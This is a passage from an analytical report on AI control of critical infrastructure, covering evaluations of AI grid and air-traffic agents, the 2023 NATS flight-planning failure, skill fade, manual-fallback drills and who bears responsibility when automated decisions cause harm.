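AI4REALNET, a European project whose three modes run from AI assistance to full AI control, is the obvious place to look for evidence from real operators. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns in simulated environments. In a February 2026 presentation, the project's coordinator said that the partners planned to combine the separate software components in April at the French grid operator RTE, and that the project would run until March 2027. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, also describes a tool that predicts when an AI agent is about to fail.

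The project's published results mostly concern the AI or the interface, and they leave open whether an operator with the AI runs a grid better than either would alone. According to CORDIS, a controller that learned by imitating good switching actions did better than others trained by reinforcement learning, but this compares one AI with another. At TenneT, Viebahn and colleagues measured how easily eight operators could use GridOptions. They didn't compare the operators' decisions using the tool with their decisions without it, or with the tool's own first choice. The project's other publications listed on CORDIS are largely about algorithms, simulation methods and design frameworks.

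Other European trials have looked at how automation affects controllers' workload. CODA, an air traffic project, uses predictions of a controller's mental state to decide when automation should take over tasks. It reports lower workload, stress and fatigue after trials that included a small real-time simulation and an exercise with controllers. By contrast, Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which automatic train operation gave traffic and network controllers more work, because the information from the trains didn't fit their existing software and procedures. A system that drives trains well could therefore still add to the load on the control room. Neither result shows who makes better decisions, because workload and stress don't measure decision quality.

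### The argument from surprise

Averages over ordinary tasks leave out the events that infrastructure companies fear most. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can handle normal variation because its training data include such variation, but that a crisis may go beyond anything in those data. Engineers can estimate how often a storm will bring down a line, but not how often to expect a risk that nobody has imagined or a disturbance whose causes become clear only afterwards.

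When a system has no adequate rule for a situation, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Power, communications and transport depend on one another, so a small error can spread far from where it started. Sharma and Pursiainen don't expect more advanced AI to solve this problem, because they think such complex systems will always produce surprises. They argue that people can reinterpret what is happening, improvise from past experience and make moral judgements about whom to help first.

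People do not necessarily handle events missing from an AI's training data better than the AI does. No training set contains everything, but operators also train on past and simulated events, and an event that nobody has imagined is new to them too. Sharma and Pursiainen concede much of this. They note that people under stress misjudge more often, pay attention to less and tolerate less complexity, so neither AI nor human judgement is enough on its own in a crisis.

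The choice between an AI and human operators in a crisis depends on which does less harm there, even if that one's performance has deteriorated more. In an invented example, an AI's failure rate rises from 2% in ordinary events to 20% in unfamiliar ones, while the operators' rises from 5% to 40%. The AI's rate has risen tenfold and the operators' eightfold, but the AI still fails half as often. Someone who looked only at the AI's decline would wrongly give control to the operators.

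The argument also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A controller trained in one company's simulator has learned only from events the simulator can produce. A general language model has learned from accounts of many accidents and engineering problems, so an event that is new to the grid may not be entirely new to the model. That might help it suggest a remedy, but the remedy could still be wrong or come too late.

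### Tests on simulated grids

The best-known tests of AI on simulated power grids are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which RTE began in 2019. Entrants submit programs that must keep a simulated grid running, mainly by rearranging substations so that no line stays overloaded. A run ends early if the grid collapses. In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. This was a sensible way to test controllers outside normal conditions, but the scores from those years are for programs that are now several generations old.

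Newer benchmarks include RL2Grid (2025), which tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) cites several others for language-model agents, such as PowerAgentBench-SS and PFBench. These agents mostly carry out engineering studies, which people do in an office with time to check the work, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could control a grid in real time.

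Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles give the clearest figures for such studies in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026). They built an agent like those in the published literature, let it call a program that calculates power flows, and ran it with one model from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. They tested it on six levels of task and grids of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), with ten attempts at each.

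| Level | Task | Successes out of 10, on both the 100-bus and 1,000-bus grids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every bus that could take a new 100-megawatt load | OpenAI 10, DeepSeek 5 |
| 2 | Check at every bus whether a new generator could supply enough reactive power, which supports voltage | OpenAI 10, DeepSeek 10 |
| 3 to 6 | Work out what happens if one or two pieces of equipment fail, how much reserve that requires, or how to relieve the problem | None |

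The details behind this table suggest that some failures came partly from the software around the models, so the table is weak evidence that AI copes with normal conditions and breaks down when something fails. At level 3, the OpenAI model focused on working out what counted as a failure and never sent a case to the power-flow program, partly because the agent lacked ready-made functions for the job. DeepSeek's failures at level 1 began when it left out part of the load. It corrected the request, but the software treated the new one as a repeat and returned the old answer.

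On the two larger grids, the agent returned nothing at any level, again because of the software around the model. A later version handles the first two levels on a grid with 10,000 buses. The zeros therefore accurately describe one prototype in mid-2026 but don't establish a limit on what language models can do.

These results also provide little evidence about performance in unforeseen crises, because checking whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line is routine planning. The agent's recommendations also didn't consistently match the numbers from its own calculations, even when the calculations were correct. This is more worrying for control rooms, because an operator who read only the summary couldn't detect the mismatch.

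The number of actions a learned controller can choose from grows with the size of the grid, and Mussi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning struggles on large grids. A good result on a small simulated grid may therefore not carry over to a national one.

### A trainee's exam for air traffic agents

Another way to test an AI is to give it a regulated exam that people in the job have to pass. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the exam that ends the five-month basic course at NATS, the British air traffic service. They left out radio communication and the more personal skills. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers hadn't seen, while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then decided whether each skill was satisfactory.

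Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for the most efficient safe routes, so neither learned to control aircraft through machine learning. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which meant delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Hawk was not satisfactory in any category. After its developers had worked through the instructors' comments, Hawk retook the exam in August and was satisfactory in every category except safety.

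Hawk kept all the aircraft far enough apart throughout, so it would have had a perfect record on a simple count of separation failures. It failed because the course teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart without further instructions, and Hawk didn't always do this. The assessor noted six such lapses and one unsafe instruction.

The instructors' standard handles surprise by requiring a plan that leaves room for a slow pilot response or a change in the wind, so nobody has to predict either. Grid operators likewise run the network so that it would survive the loss of any one line. Such margins give a controller some protection against events it has never encountered, but not against events that exceed the margins, such as the loss of five lines at once.

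The exam covers only an early stage of training, and the instructors' scores agreed only moderately well with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the instructors were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading trainees, so the method seems fair to both.

### What a year without failures proves

Once an AI is in service, its supporters can point to its record. The calculation behind the 59 simulator crews applies here too. If every decision has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* decisions without a failure would have only a 5% chance:

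(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

An AI that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 35,040 a year. If none of them fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 35,040, or about one failure in 11,680 decisions. At that rate the AI would fail three times a year on average, so a year without failures doesn't rule out an AI that fails that often. Making decisions more often lowers the bound per decision but leaves the bound per year at three failures. To show by this method that the AI fails less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years without a failure.

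Even this is too generous, because the decisions aren't independent. The weather, the demand and the state of the network at 14:15 are nearly the same as at 14:00, so an AI that got the first decision right will probably get the second right too. A calm week contains 672 decisions but perhaps only a handful of real tests. The bound depends heavily on what counts as one test:

| What counts as one independent test | Tests in the year | Upper bound on failures |
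|---|---|---|
| Each 15-minute decision | 35,040 | 0.0086% of decisions |
| Each day | 365 | 0.82% of days |
| Each severe storm, if there were four | 4 | 53% of storms |

The last row uses the exact formula because the shortcut doesn't work for such a small number. Even after a year without a failure, the AI might fail in half of all severe storms. If a kind of event didn't occur, *n* is zero and the record puts no upper limit on the failure rate. Swissgrid's autopilot, in live operation since 2025, has this problem, as does any system with a short record.

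Updates make a controller's operating record even weaker evidence, because a retrained controller may behave differently from the version that produced the record. Ten companies using the same software also can't simply add their years of operation together, because a flaw that one of them hasn't encountered may be present in all ten systems.

A few successes prove as little about human operators as they do about an AI system. A control room that has come through four storms may still fail in the fifth. Because people differ from shift to shift, their mistakes may be less alike than those of identical copies of a program, but they share the same training and procedures, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

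A company can learn more from the same year by recording how close each decision came to failing, as the instructors did in Carvell and colleagues' study. If the AI repeatedly leaves a line at 99% of its limit, engineers can see the danger long before the line trips. They still learn nothing about kinds of event that never came up.

### What data would decide each claim

To test the claim that teams of operators and AI outperform AI alone, researchers would have to give the same simulated disturbances to experienced operators alone, a current AI alone, operators who approve the AI's proposals, and operators who divide the work with the AI. Some of the AI's proposals should be wrong, at roughly the rate expected in service. The researchers should report how often operators rejected right and wrong proposals, and score the outcomes by customers cut off or equipment damaged, because a count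 of correct answers would hide the rare errors that justify having a person there. If a team does less harm than the AI alone, the claim holds for that kind of decision. If a team does less harm than operators alone but no less than the AI alone, the case for keeping the operator has to rest on something other than performance, such as accountability.

Testing the claim that operators handle surprises better than AI requires disturbances that are new to both. People who work for neither the developer nor the grid company should design them, after the developer has stopped changing the AI. A famous blackout would be unsuitable, since a general model may have learned from the published inquiry and the operators have probably read it. The operators and the AI should also face ordinary disturbances, so that researchers can tell whether a weakness is general or specific to new events. The claim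 is right if operators do less harm than the AI in the new events, regardless of how the two compare in ordinary ones.

Researchers would also need 29 independent events without a failure to be 95% confident that an AI, or a team of operators, fails in fewer than one in ten such events. No single company sees that many strange disturbances. A regulator could collect them by asking every grid company for its oddest incident of the year, and could keep the details from AI developers until the test is over.

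## Whether the system can still be run without AI

Operators who would handle a crisis better than the AI still need to be able to take over from it. All four views assume that they can. An operator who rejects the AI's plan needs another way to run the grid, rules for shifting authority work only if there is someone to shift it back to, and a company that promises to switch off a faulty AI has to be able to run the system without it.

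To take over from the AI, a company needs enough people on shift who remember how to do the work, tools that work without the AI, and current data. The system also has to be in a state that people can manage, and it may no longer be if the company has used AI to run it closer to its limits.

### A day of manual flight plans

The UK's air traffic service, NATS, had to fall back on manual work when conventional software failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. No AI was involved, but the case is useful because an independent panel measured what the fallback could do. Its findings are in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

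The software takes each airline's flight plan, works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace and passes the details to controllers. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, DVL, as Deauville in France. The software chose Deauville as the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It then matched the code to Devil's Lake in the original plan, so the aircraft seemed to leave the UK before it arrived. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep bad data away from controllers.

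The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. It had its own power supply and room, but it ran the same software. NATS kept it mainly in case the primary system's hardware failed. Both systems had disconnected within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

Staff then entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. The main control centre had only seven terminals for this work, because staff usually needed them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

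| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | The on-call engineer reaches the site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour, and the stored flight data run out two minutes later |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers speak to the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
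| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Controllers had four hours of stored flight data when the software stopped, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed route, speed or height. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there are too many changes for staff to enter by hand, however much data is stored. Staff therefore concentrated on aircraft already in the air.

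Restarting the software didn't help, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again each time engineers reconnected it. NATS waited more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, partly because its engineers were following the normal steps for escalating a problem. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

The fallback kept people safe by grounding most aircraft, and the panel found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. More than 700,000 travellers were affected, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, according to Travel Weekly's *Report issued into August 2023 bank holiday air traffic control meltdown*. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

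NATS estimated that about 200 more staff, rostered round the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could match 80% of the software's capacity by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, and would pay for themselves if they prevented the entire loss from a failure like this at least once every seven to nine years. The previous major NATS failure was in December 2014, almost nine years earlier, so the cost alone doesn't make the idea unreasonable. But the extra staff wouldn't help with every kind of failure, and NATS expected so much manual entry to cause an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified a full manual fallback.

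The panel recommended more modest changes. It said NATS should look for ways to keep more airspace open during a failure, have skilled engineers on site at busy times, and review how it tests software and where its backups use different software. Airlines, airports and NATS should rehearse major failures together. The panel also wanted the regulator to consider how much traffic a fallback could handle when choosing which systems to audit. Until then, the regulator had looked mainly at safety and had not audited the changes to this software.

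The industry held its first joint rehearsal in February 2025 and plans one every year, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025). In its *Addendum* (2026), the regulator counts all 34 recommendations as complete or part of its continuing work. The addendum doesn't include a new figure for manual capacity, so an outsider can't tell how many flights NATS could now handle if the same thing happened again.

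In July 2024 the panel also reported that the original 2018 software contained a check that would have sent the faulty plan to staff and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known that it existed. A company that retrains its AI every month could lose part of its fallback in the same way, so it has to test the fallback again after major updates.

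### How fast people lose the skill

The best measurements of the skill loss that Bainbridge described come from cockpits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a company shouldn't count on experienced staff to retain skills they rarely practise.

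In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues in 2014, pilots who relied on automation kept their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists these thinking skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Control-room work consists mostly of such thinking, so reliance on automation may harm it more than it harms flying.

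The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The result is a reason to measure how well control-room operators work without AI after they have been using it, but it doesn't show how much skill they would lose.

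Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. They also take an operating test every year. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But reactor operators might meet the shift requirement by watching AI run the plant, which would give them no practice at running it themselves.

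Gan and Gan also show why a company might let skills fade even if it understands the risk. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the company pays to keep its people in practice. The better the checker, the less those people add while it works, so the company spends less on practice. In a numerical illustration, the company with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the company with the worst catches 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the first company catches only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, but they show why a good record with the AI running is not evidence that people would do well without it.

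Retraining people after the AI fails takes too long to help at first. Suppose a company needs ten practised operators to run its grid without AI, a tenth of its practised operators fall out of practice each month, and retraining takes four months to work. Their number will fall by a tenth three times before retraining helps, so the company has to start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or about 14.

There is much less evidence from grid control rooms. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. They said that the grid now needs more active balancing and that automation is essential. They also worried about the reliability of automation, stress and the skills they would need, partly because they had previously had to cope with too many tools and outdated systems. The sample is too small to represent the profession,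 and the survey was about automation in general. It measured opinions, so it can't show whether operators' skills had declined.

In an earlier thesis, *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) reports that experts expect automation to make operators' work more passive, which would cause difficulties when systems fail. She concludes that operators will need regular training to remain able to run the grid manually.

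### When the grid itself depends on the AI

Even good operators may be unable to take over if the company has used AI to get more out of the same equipment. Companies are under strong pressure to do this because new power lines are expensive and slow to build. Svensson says Nordic grid companies are replacing rules of thumb with algorithms that calculate more precisely how much power the network can carry. They are also automating the activation of a reserve that operators have mostly ordered by telephone. Nordic companies also use automatic protection schemes to gain capacity, according to *System Integrity Protection Schemes* (2025). None of this requires AI, but AI could take it further.

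In a constructed example, two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts indefinitely, and either can carry more for 15 minutes before a relay disconnects it. If one line fails, all the power moves to the other. An AI can cut the flow within seconds by adjusting power stations and batteries, so the company sends 1,400 megawatts through the pair. Operators working by telephone can reduce the flow by only 20 megawatts a minute, and they first need time to work out what has happened. The most they could safely manage is:

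Highest manageable flow = 1,000 + 20 × (15 − minutes before they start)

| Who responds to a failed line | Minutes before they start | Highest manageable flow |
|---|---|---|
| Practised operators | 5 | 1,200 megawatts |
| Operators out of practice | 10 | 1,100 megawatts |
| AI | Almost none | 1,400 megawatts, as the company has set it |

If the AI stops while the lines carry 1,400 megawatts, even the practised operators need ten minutes to bring the flow down to 1,200. If a line fails at the start of that time, they can't save the other, even if nobody makes a mistake. The company created this danger when it raised the flow, but nobody would have seen it as long as the AI worked.

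Airspace has an advantage here because NATS could keep aircraft on the ground until the number in the air matched what its staff could handle. A grid company that needs to reduce the load quickly may have to cut off customers. It could avoid this by never exceeding the load its staff can manage without the AI, but would then give up much of the capacity the AI was meant to provide. A compromise that gives up less capacity is to exceed that limit only when a separate, simpler controller can reduce the load if the AI stops. This extends the automatic fallback already used with some learned controllers, but the simpler controller must not rely on the same software and data as the AI.

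### Proof of 72 hours without AI

One proposal would require institutions to prove that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. Each institution would have to show how quickly its staff could stabilise the system, how many errors they made and what share had practised. It would also have to define in advance what triggers switching the AI off and who may order it. CISA and ASD's ACSC already recommend setting such triggers, but setting them doesn't show that staff can run the system without AI.

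The proposal's main strength is that it requires a test instead of accepting a promise. The test is also long enough to expose problems that an hour's exercise would miss, such as tired staff and old data. Three days is somewhat arbitrary, though. NATS restored its software in about six hours, while a company that suspects an attacker has altered its AI might need weeks to check it. A better duration would be based on how long the company would need to repair or replace each system.

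The level of service a system must maintain matters more than how long it must run without AI. NATS kept its airspace safe with less than a tenth of its normal processing capacity, and could perhaps have done so for three days. That would pass if the regulator required only safety, but might not if it also required a minimum number of flights. A safe shutdown might be enough for a chemical plant, but a water company has to keep supplying water.

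The drill would cost much less than permanent readiness. If a control room needs four extra people at all times to work without AI, a three-day drill with 12-hour shifts takes 24 extra shifts. Keeping those four posts filled all year would take about 20 employees, since each post needs nearly five people working 35-hour weeks. A company could save money by training office staff and calling them in, but it would have to operate safely until they arrived. NATS's on-call engineer took about an hour and a half to reach the site.

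A live drill could also cause a blackout. In the two-line example, switching off the AI at 1,400 megawatts would be reckless. The company could lower the flow first, but then it would test an easier system than the one it normally runs. A simulator avoids the danger and lets operators practise for a storm or a failed line, but it may not reveal that an old terminal no longer works or that nobody can find a password. A company therefore needs both live drills and simulators.

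The hardest objection is that AI does some work people never did, so there is no manual skill to preserve. For example, no operator ever compared billions of cooling settings every five minutes. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, expect grid planning to involve more choices by customers and industry than people can process, and warn that people may stop understanding the system the AI depends on. They suggest that actions with serious consequences may need designs that include a fallback and conditions for manual operation.

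The proposal can meet this objection if running a system "without AI" can include using simpler automation. Fixed rules can cool a data centre, though less efficiently, and a grid can run without AI if it carries less power. The company should have to prove that it can operate with the simpler method and the reduced capacity for long enough. If it can't, because the AI does something essential that no simpler method can do, switching the AI off isn't a real option, and the regulator should know that before approving the system.

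### What New York has asked its utilities

New York's regulators have begun to collect some of the information such a test would need. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI, and their policies and procedures for it, within 60 days. The order starts an inquiry, although a Utility Dive headline called it an audit. The headline also quoted a risk of "growing dependency", which is the regulators' concern and not a finding that any utility has become dependent.

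The commission worries that AI may invent information, malfunction because of configuration errors or attacks, and prove brittle, which could harm safety and reliability. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common standards for governing AI. Utilities must also disclose what kind of model they use and will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The uses known so far include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and serving customers. A utility could probably manage without most of these for a few days.

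Repeated reports could show AI spreading from this kind of work into control, but a list of uses can't show whether staff could still do the work themselves. For each use, the commission could learn much more by asking what the utility would do if the AI were unavailable for three days, when it last tried this and what happened.

### A drill for one control room

A grid company could start with a drill in which staff perform a single function without AI, such as relieving overloaded lines. Before the drill, it should decide who can stop it and what counts as success, for example that no customers are cut off and every line stays within its limits.

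The crew would first face the failure in a simulator, using data from one of the year's most difficult days and without knowing when the AI would stop. The company should choose crews from the normal roster, including the night shift, because volunteers would probably do better than average. The exercise should continue past a shift change and after stored forecasts become useless. A two-hour drill at NATS would have ended before the stored flight data ran out.

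Next, the company would switch off the AI for the same function on the real grid, on a quiet day with flows already below the manual limit. The AI could keep calculating in the background, with its results visible only to a supervisor who can restore it. Engineers should also practise finding a fault and calling the vendor, since NATS lost much of its time on those steps. Once the AI is back on, it should only give advice until the crew has compared its proposals with their own actions.

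| What to measure | What the company can do with the result |
|---|---|
| Minutes until the crew have the system stable | Set the highest load at which it may rely on them |
| Work completed per hour, as a share of normal | Decide how much service it can promise during a failure |
| Wrong actions and missed problems, compared with the same crew using AI | Choose what to practise |
| Age of the data behind each decision | Find out when the crew start working blind |
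| Extra people needed, and when they arrived | Set staffing and on-call rules |
| Tools that stopped working along with the AI | Replace them or separate them from the AI |
| Time to diagnose the fault and restore the AI | Decide how long the fallback has to last |

The company should repeat the simulator exercise with heavier loads until crews begin to fail. If crews can manage 1,200 megawatts but the grid often carries 1,400, the company has to lower the flow, install an independent controller or tell its regulator that it can't safely run the grid without the AI at the higher load.

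## Who is accountable when a decision causes harm

A grid company that tells its regulator it can't run safely without its AI has at least made clear who took the risk, which most companies have not done. If an AI opens the wrong switch and a district loses power, whoever has to explain the failure to the regulator may not be the one who has to pay for the damage or the one who deserves blame.

Being answerable means having to account for what happened and accept the regulator's orders or penalties. The infrastructure company is normally answerable, whichever person or program chose the action. Being liable means having to pay for damage, which the law sometimes requires even of someone who did nothing wrong. Blame is fair only if a person knew enough and could have acted differently, but a manager may deserve it for a reckless decision that happened to hurt no one.

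### When nobody could have known

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes the best-known argument that harm can leave nobody to blame. It starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does that and someone is harmed, the user is responsible, because they knew what would happen and chose to start it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

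A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may have proved that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The wait was not a defect in the ordinary sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly take the blame, and that society will have to face this responsibility gap because it won't give up such machines.

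The argument is convincing about the single wait, but much less convincing about the decision to install the lifts. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. In infrastructure, responsibility is mainly about the decision to deploy such a system. A chief engineer who lets a controller experiment on a live grid knows that some experiments will go wrong, though not which ones, and has to decide whether that is acceptable.

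People also have a better chance of understanding many industrial controllers than they had with the lifts. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months before it moved a valve by itself. A gap remains when people test a controller properly and set sensible limits, but it still does harm that none of them could have foreseen. Matthias compares such cases to a NASA technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. That seems tolerable if such cases are rare and somebody compensates the victims.

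### How blame finds the operator

After an accident, people seldom conclude that nobody was to blame, so the greater danger may be that they blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

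At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, and the tank they used to judge it stayed full. The accident began with a clogged filter, a recurring problem that managers had ignored. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

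Elish finds a similar pattern after the loss of Air France flight 447. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the airspeed sensors on this model and had begun to replace them. The way regulators certify autopilots encourages this blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

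In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver may well have deserved some blame, since she was apparently watching a television programme, but Uber had relied on her to stay alert while the car drove itself.

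These few famous accidents were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing the cause by the time the accidents became public. An operator whose mistake is visible on the first day is much easier to blame.

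In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, but prosecutors appealed. The companies said they would appeal against the conviction. So a court may eventually hold companies responsible rather than the people at the controls. But the conviction came 17 years after the crash, and the maximum fine was €225,000 for each company.

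### What would make blame fair

One response to both problems is to settle who is responsible when designing a system, rather than after an accident. This is the aim of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) calls tracking and tracing.

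Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If the people responsible for a grid care more about supplying a hospital than a car park, the AI's choice should change when the hospital's supply is at risk. A program that attaches the same penalty to every overloaded line, whatever it supplies, fails this condition.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have and their own moral responsibility for those effects. This answers part of Matthias's argument, because nobody has to predict each action. If a company runs a controller that no one understands well enough, whoever approved that arrangement can fairly be blamed for it.

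Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority, a rule from research on automated cars. Only people can bear responsibility, so any authority an AI has must be traceable to specific engineers, managers or operators. Holding an operator responsible would not meet this standard if they had a stop button but no time to use it. The company would have to give the operator enough time or accept that someone else is responsible.

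The theory has limits as a practical test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they don't say how much control is enough. Liu and Xu report that the term has no agreed definition and is too vague to apply directly as law. Control also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, give the example of a drug dealer who has effective control of an attack dog. A grid company could likewise decide, with full understanding, to let one district suffer most of the blackouts, though it would at least be clear who was to blame.

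### One switching action, three ways

This constructed example applies the rule about ability and authority to a control room. A vendor's update makes its AI read the list of out-of-service power lines every 30 minutes instead of every minute. The release notes mention the change. An engineer at the grid company installs the update without repeating the switching tests.

Three weeks later, the AI reads the list at 14:00. At 14:05 a repair crew takes a backup line out of service, and the outage appears on a separate screen in the control room. At 14:12 another line becomes overloaded. To relieve it, the AI chooses to open a coupler at a nearby substation, which would be safe if the backup line were working. The simulator uses the same 14:00 list and finds no problem. When the coupler opens, 20,000 customers lose power for two hours. A man who depends on a breathing machine at home is seriously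 injured, and a supermarket loses its frozen food.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Hybrid | AI-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | The operator approved the action at 14:15 | The AI acted at 14:15 because the operator hadn't chosen a remedy | The AI acted at 14:12 |
| **Operator** | Had three minutes, and could have checked the other screen and refused | Knew about the outage from a call with the crew, and could have cancelled the action | Learned of the action when the power failed, and could only have suspended the AI beforehand |
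| **Company** | Had the release notes, and could have repeated the tests or put both facts on one screen | Could also have made the AI wait while the operator was working on another remedy | Could also have required a fresh list before the AI opened this coupler |
| **Vendor** | Knew the list might be old, and could have shown its age beside the proposal | Could also have made the AI read the list again before taking over | Could also have made the AI refuse to act on an old list |
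| **Where a gap may open** | Between the person who approved and the people who made a good decision unlikely | At the handover, if the operator and the company's engineers each relied on the other to stop the AI | Between company and vendor, if each expected the other to test the update |

When a human approves a harmful action, others share the responsibility, but investigators may be tempted to stop at the operator. It would be fairer to test other qualified operators with the same screens, the same alarms and three minutes to decide. If most of them also approve the action, replacing this operator would not have prevented the accident. The Halden experiment, in which operators missed false green ticks, suggests it is quite possible that most would approve it.

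The hybrid case is the hardest to judge, because the operator knew the vital fact and the AI had the authority to act. If the screen clearly showed that the AI would take over at 14:15, the operator should probably have cancelled the takeover. If the operator thought that starting to prepare another remedy would stop the countdown, whoever designed the handover is more at fault.

Under AI-centred control, the operator is accountable for almost nothing, and the company can't claim that a person on shift made the decision. This makes responsibility clearer than under human-in-the-loop or hybrid control, as long as the contract specifies who tests updates.

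None of these is Matthias's gap, because someone at the vendor and someone at the company had enough information to prevent the accident. Suppose instead that the list was up to date and both firms had tested the update thoroughly, but a learned controller opened the coupler because of a combination of wind and demand that nobody had thought to test. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the company would still have to answer to its regulator, and the injured man would still need compensation.

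### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly settles what companies must do and show to regulators. It gives most duties to the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the grid company is the deployer, but a company that builds AI for its own control room is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, contains both definitions. It also defines "operator" as a provider, deployer, importer or similar party, which may confuse readers from the industry, who use the word for the person on shift.

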